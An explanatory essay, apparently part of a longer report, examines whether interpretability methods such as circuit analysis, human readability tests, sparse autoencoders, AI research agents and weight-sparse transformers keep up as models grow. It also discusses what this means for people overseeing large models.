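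The same percentage of unexplained neurons amounts to more neurons in a larger model. Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that they don't yet understand 2–4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. If 3% of its neurons were unexplained, that would be about 49,000 neurons, compared with about 9,200 for the same share of GPT-2 XL. Researchers would have to explain all but 0.56% of Qwen3-32B's neurons to bring its total down to 9,200.

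The number of neuron pairs grows faster than the number of neurons. A model with $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so GPT-2 XL has 47 billion pairs and Qwen3-32B has 1.3 trillion, about 28 times as many. If 3% of neurons are unexplained, 5.9% of pairs include at least one unexplained neuron. In Qwen3-32B, that is 79 billion pairs, more than the total number in GPT-2 XL.

Most of these pairs probably don't matter. One neuron directly affects a later one only to the extent that its output weights line up with the later neuron's input weights, and many neurons contribute almost nothing on a given token. An overseer would want to know how many interactions affect the model's answers, but nobody can work that out from the model's dimensions.

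### Circuit analysis on a 70-billion-parameter model

The circuit for a single task may grow much more slowly than the model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They examined how the model answers a multiple-choice question with the right letter once it has worked out which answer is correct.

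Researchers used methods developed on small models to study how a larger model answers multiple-choice questions. They measured how much each part of the model adds directly to the correct letter's score, looked at where attention heads attend, and used activation patching. They found that 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward blocks supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When they replaced the activations of all 45 parts with those from a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter. Some heads gather information from the text of the correct answer, and later "correct letter" heads use it to attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output.

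The 32 heads are 0.6% of Chinchilla's attention heads, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing a name used 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. But the tasks are different, and the 45 parts cover only the last steps of Chinchilla's circuit.

Lieberum and colleagues had less success working out what the heads represent. They could compress the signals that correct letter heads use to choose a letter into three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that these dimensions stood for "the Nth item in a list". Changing the punctuation between answers made no difference, as this guess predicts. But when they relabelled the answers with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When they used the numbers 1 to 4, the model did badly and the heads did not seem to help at all. The heads therefore use something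 partly general and partly specific to A, B, C and D. The researchers also could not satisfactorily explain why the two parts with the largest direct effects mattered much less when patched.

It isn't clear that the large Chinchilla model's size is why the account of its mechanism was incomplete. The account of GPT-2 small's circuit was incomplete too, and the researchers couldn't run the same analysis on smaller Chinchilla models because those models couldn't do the task. The study is good evidence that people can locate a mechanism in a large model with methods from small ones, but not that the mechanism is harder to understand there.

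Researchers have since studied models with well over 70 billion parameters. In *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says his company has repeated one of its methods at the scale of Kimi K3. The method looks at which concepts become active as a model reads a dataset, and uses them to predict what the model will learn from it. Balsam argues that interpretability's reputation as a science of toy models is out of date. His company sells interpretability tools, but he is probably right about this, since Anthropic has also used attribution graphs and the J-lens on commercial models. Neither company claims to have explained most of what such a model does.

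### Asking people to predict what a unit responds to

The most direct test of whether larger networks have parts that are harder to interpret comes from image recognition. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Some were trained on a million images and others on 400 million. The smallest was GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which contains the cat and car neuron.

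The researchers chose units at random. A unit in these networks is a neuron or a group of neurons that detect the same thing in different parts of an image. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to pick which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time. About 30 people judged each of 767 units, and the researchers discarded responses from people who seemed inattentive.

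When the example images were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and neither larger networks nor larger datasets helped. People did slightly worse on two of the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. They also did worse when the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit.

The 80% also came from an easy test, since the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. The researchers repeated the experiment on two networks with less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the images came from the 99th percentile of activations, and with synthetic examples people did little better than chance. The units people found easy in the original test were not reliably the ones they found easy in the harder test. Labels based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore be misleading in a network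 of any size.

The comparison between sizes is weaker because the networks differed in design as well as size, and the largest was tiny by current standards. Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1, which he found readable at every size, allow a cleaner comparison because they share a design. But he relied on his own judgement, while Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether strangers could make correct predictions. Someone should run the Zimmermann test on Cammarata's networks.

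Cost has been an obstacle. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing Qwen3-32B's neurons would cost nearly $6 million, and would only measure how readable they are, not explain them. Zimmermann and colleagues released their data so that others could develop automatic measures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes some, including one for how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and one for whether they contain several distinct themes. It compares these measures with people's judgements in user studies.

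*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found that language models contain both neurons with a single meaning and features spread over several neurons. It is still uncertain whether individual parts become harder to interpret as language models grow, and the answer may depend on how strictly researchers test their interpretations.

### What a larger dictionary costs

There is better evidence that larger models are harder to analyze with sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on a series of OpenAI models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. With the number of active entries fixed, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

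Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary had 16 million entries and reconstructed the activations of one layer of GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on the usual measure, where setting the activations to zero scores 0%. That score is misleading because zeroing the activations wrecks the model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The researchers therefore calculated how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 running on the reconstruction, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4 had used. By this measure, the dictionary lost the improvement that came from the other 90% of the compute, which may include much of what made GPT-4 better than smaller models.

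They also fitted a formula for the error on GPT-4. With 32 entries active at a time, it comes to roughly

$$L(n) \approx 1.5\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

where $n$ is the number of entries and $L$ is the share of variance left unexplained. One million entries leave about 36% unexplained, 16 million leave 30%, and a billion would leave 25%, if the formula holds that far. No dictionary of this kind would get below 20%. Allowing more active entries lowers this floor slightly.

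Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor on the autoencoders' error. They suggest that the activations contain other kinds of structure, or noise. An overseer can ignore noise, but a larger dictionary wouldn't reveal structure such as the curves that autoencoders cut into pieces. Goodfire has developed one possible remedy, "block-sparse featurizers", which describe each feature with several numbers instead of one.

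Larger dictionaries also need more training data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. If the compute per token grows in proportion to $n$, total compute grows as $n^{1.65}$, so doubling the dictionary takes about three times as much compute, and going from 16 million entries to a billion takes about 900 times as much. These estimates are only rough, because Gao and colleagues say that the trend for tokens must break down at some point. In a 2024 article carried by Deccan Herald, Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability team, said that the largest models probably contain billions of features, and that finding them all would be too expensive for all but the richest AI companies.

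An open-ended search of a model's internals takes more resources as the model grows. Methods that look for something specific don't have this problem. A probe is a single direction however large the model is, and the J-lens needs only one matrix per layer.

### Structure that only larger models have

Matching an answer to its letter is a clear example of something smaller models can't do. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Lieberum and colleagues scored the 7-billion-parameter model on the text of its answers instead, it got 32%, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't give the letter. Only the largest model beat guessing on an artificial test that required no factual knowledge. Someone who had studied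 only the smaller models would not have found the correct letter heads, or at least not functioning ones.

The researchers suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because matching letters is inherently hard. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) offers a reason why rarity would matter more in a small model. When training includes a rare task, it adjusts some weights to suit that task. In a small model, frequent tasks rely on the same weights, so training on them undoes the adjustment before the rare task comes up again. A larger model keeps part of the adjustment and can build on it the next time.

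To test this, the researchers inserted an artificial comparison task into the training data, with $N$ examples every $N$ batches, so the total number of examples was the same whether they came one at a time or in widely spaced groups. Long gaps made the model worse at the task, while short ones made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model forgets between groups.

If this explanation is right, the structure that only larger models have would mostly concern rare things, which dictionaries are worst at finding, as the tests on Claude 3 Sonnet showed. Open-ended searches would therefore be less likely to find it. Researchers could get a small model to learn a rare task by training it on more examples of that task, and then study the mechanism there, but they would have to know which task to choose.

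Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report a much more dramatic threshold. They ran about 26,000 exam questions through Pythia models of ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained a dictionary of 512 entries on the largest model, had a language model label the entries, and kept those whose labels passed a test on new examples. They then matched the labels to nine subjects, such as physics and law, and measured the share of these entries that became active at other stages of training, in other layers and in smaller models.

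In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, fewer than 5% of the entries were active. The share jumped by 93 percentage points, to about 95%, between the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and changed little in larger models. During the largest model's training, the share rose from under 3% in the first thousand steps to over 99% at the end. Entries from early layers were active near the start of the network, mostly inactive in the middle, and partly active again at the end.

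Much of the apparent difference between smaller and larger models could come from the tool. Its entries describe how the finished 12-billion-parameter model arranges its activations, so a smaller model that represented physics in a different arrangement would seem not to represent it at all. To compare sizes, Sawmya and colleagues rotated each smaller model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible. One check of the match, which compares the angles between pairs of questions, gave a correlation of only 0.34 for the smallest model. The correlation rose sharply from 410 million parameters onwards, which is also where the concepts appear. The concepts may therefore seem to appear there because the rotation starts to work. It is also possible that the smaller models really lack the concepts, which would make them hard to match.

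The dictionary also allowed only one active entry per question. If a small model's activations were all closest to the same few entries, the rest would never be active, and this could turn a gradual change into a sudden one.

The results over training suggest the same problem. The share of active dictionary entries fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points in the next 10,000. It seems unlikely that the model lost a third of its concepts and quickly relearned them. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that it may have been reorganising its representations, in which case the dictionary entries no longer matched where the concepts were represented.

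Some labels are also odd, such as "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis", which counts as a chemistry concept. The test for each label used only five examples where the entry was active and five where it wasn't.

A simple check would be to train a new probe for each subject on each model. The probes would probably work even on the model with 160 million parameters, because the words alone usually distinguish a physics question from a law question. So the study is weak evidence that small models lack these concepts. It is better evidence of a practical danger: a dictionary made for one model can miss nearly everything in another, even when the concepts are there.

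### AI agents as inspectors

Larger models have more parts to interpret, and the usual reply is that AI can interpret them. Language models already label dictionary entries and neurons, and agents now run their own experiments. Goodfire's research agent, Silico, costs $1,000 a month, which the company says covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week. At that price, one experiment on each of the 49,000 unexplained neurons would cost between $1.1 million and $2.3 million. These neurons are probably hard to explain and may need more than one experiment each, but a large developer could afford that.

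Label quality may be a bigger problem than cost. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The scoring method from OpenAI's 2023 neuron project gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop", although the feature was inactive for most of them. They say this kind of failure gets more severe as features become more specific, which happens as dictionaries grow. Testing whether a label is too broad means checking it against a lot of text where the feature might be inactive, which they found extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge.

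Agents can be very good at following a lead. Balsam says that models consistently answered yes when asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced this to a single neuron that tracked the number of drinks but didn't respond strongly enough. Amplifying the neuron corrected the answer, and Balsam says there were no side effects. But the question had already come from a dataset of strange replies. In AuditBench, where the agent had to work out what was wrong, good evidence often didn't help it. Agents are therefore a better answer to the objection that there are too many parts to read than to the objection that nobody knows which combinations to worry about.

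Some interventions may also work better in larger models. The concept-vector study in *Science* found newer, larger models easier to steer, and J-lens swaps succeeded more often in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Perhaps larger models represent familiar concepts more cleanly. That would help an overseer who already has a concept in mind, but the overseer would learn nothing about untested directions by steering successfully along a known one.

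### Models with most of their weights removed

Developers could train models that are easier to read than ordinary ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give the details of OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

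One of the circuits determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and uses a high average as a sign of nesting. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which shows that understanding a readable model can reveal an unknown flaw in ordinary ones.

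When researchers enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, so that each neuron had fewer connections, the model became both more capable and easier to interpret. This bears on the claim that size causes opacity. At least in these small models, the density of connections seems to affect interpretability more than the number of parts does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually. This was not true of the dense models it tested, even though one of them, Pythia 70M, is very small.

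Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, so matching a dense model that cost $10 million to train would take $1 billion to $10 billion. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

Even in these models, it is hard to find a circuit without starting from a task. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them, so someone might find it just by looking. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and some smaller parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They thought that circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day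 to interpret.

Gao and colleagues suggest two ways around the computation that sparse models require. One is to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and learn which mechanisms to look for in larger ones. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test on a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other type. Developers could do this for a narrow subject such as deception or refusal, which would take much less computation than covering everything a model does, but they would again have to choose the subject first. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which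 case no amount of sparsity would help.

### Release dates and discovery dates

Discoveries about a model usually come well after its release:

| Model | Released | Discovery | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 2014 | The cat and car neuron | 2020, reinterpreted in 2026 |
| GPT-2 small | 2019 | The circuit for choosing a name | 2022 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A dictionary of 16 million entries | June 2024 |
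| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | Planning a rhyme | March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | The J-space | July 2026 |

The gap has shrunk from years to months. However, these are well-known results, not a fair sample, and the developers knew about their own findings before publishing them. Models also change faster than they used to. Between releasing Sonnet 4.5 and describing its J-space, Anthropic announced Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Research on a model also continues after its successors arrive. The Cognitive Revolution notes that research on Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, is still producing new findings.

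The delay matters less when a finding or method carries over to other models, as the J-lens did, and more when a structure first appears in the new model. A developer can rerun known methods before a release, but judging by this record, discovering a kind of structure that nobody has described before would probably take months longer.
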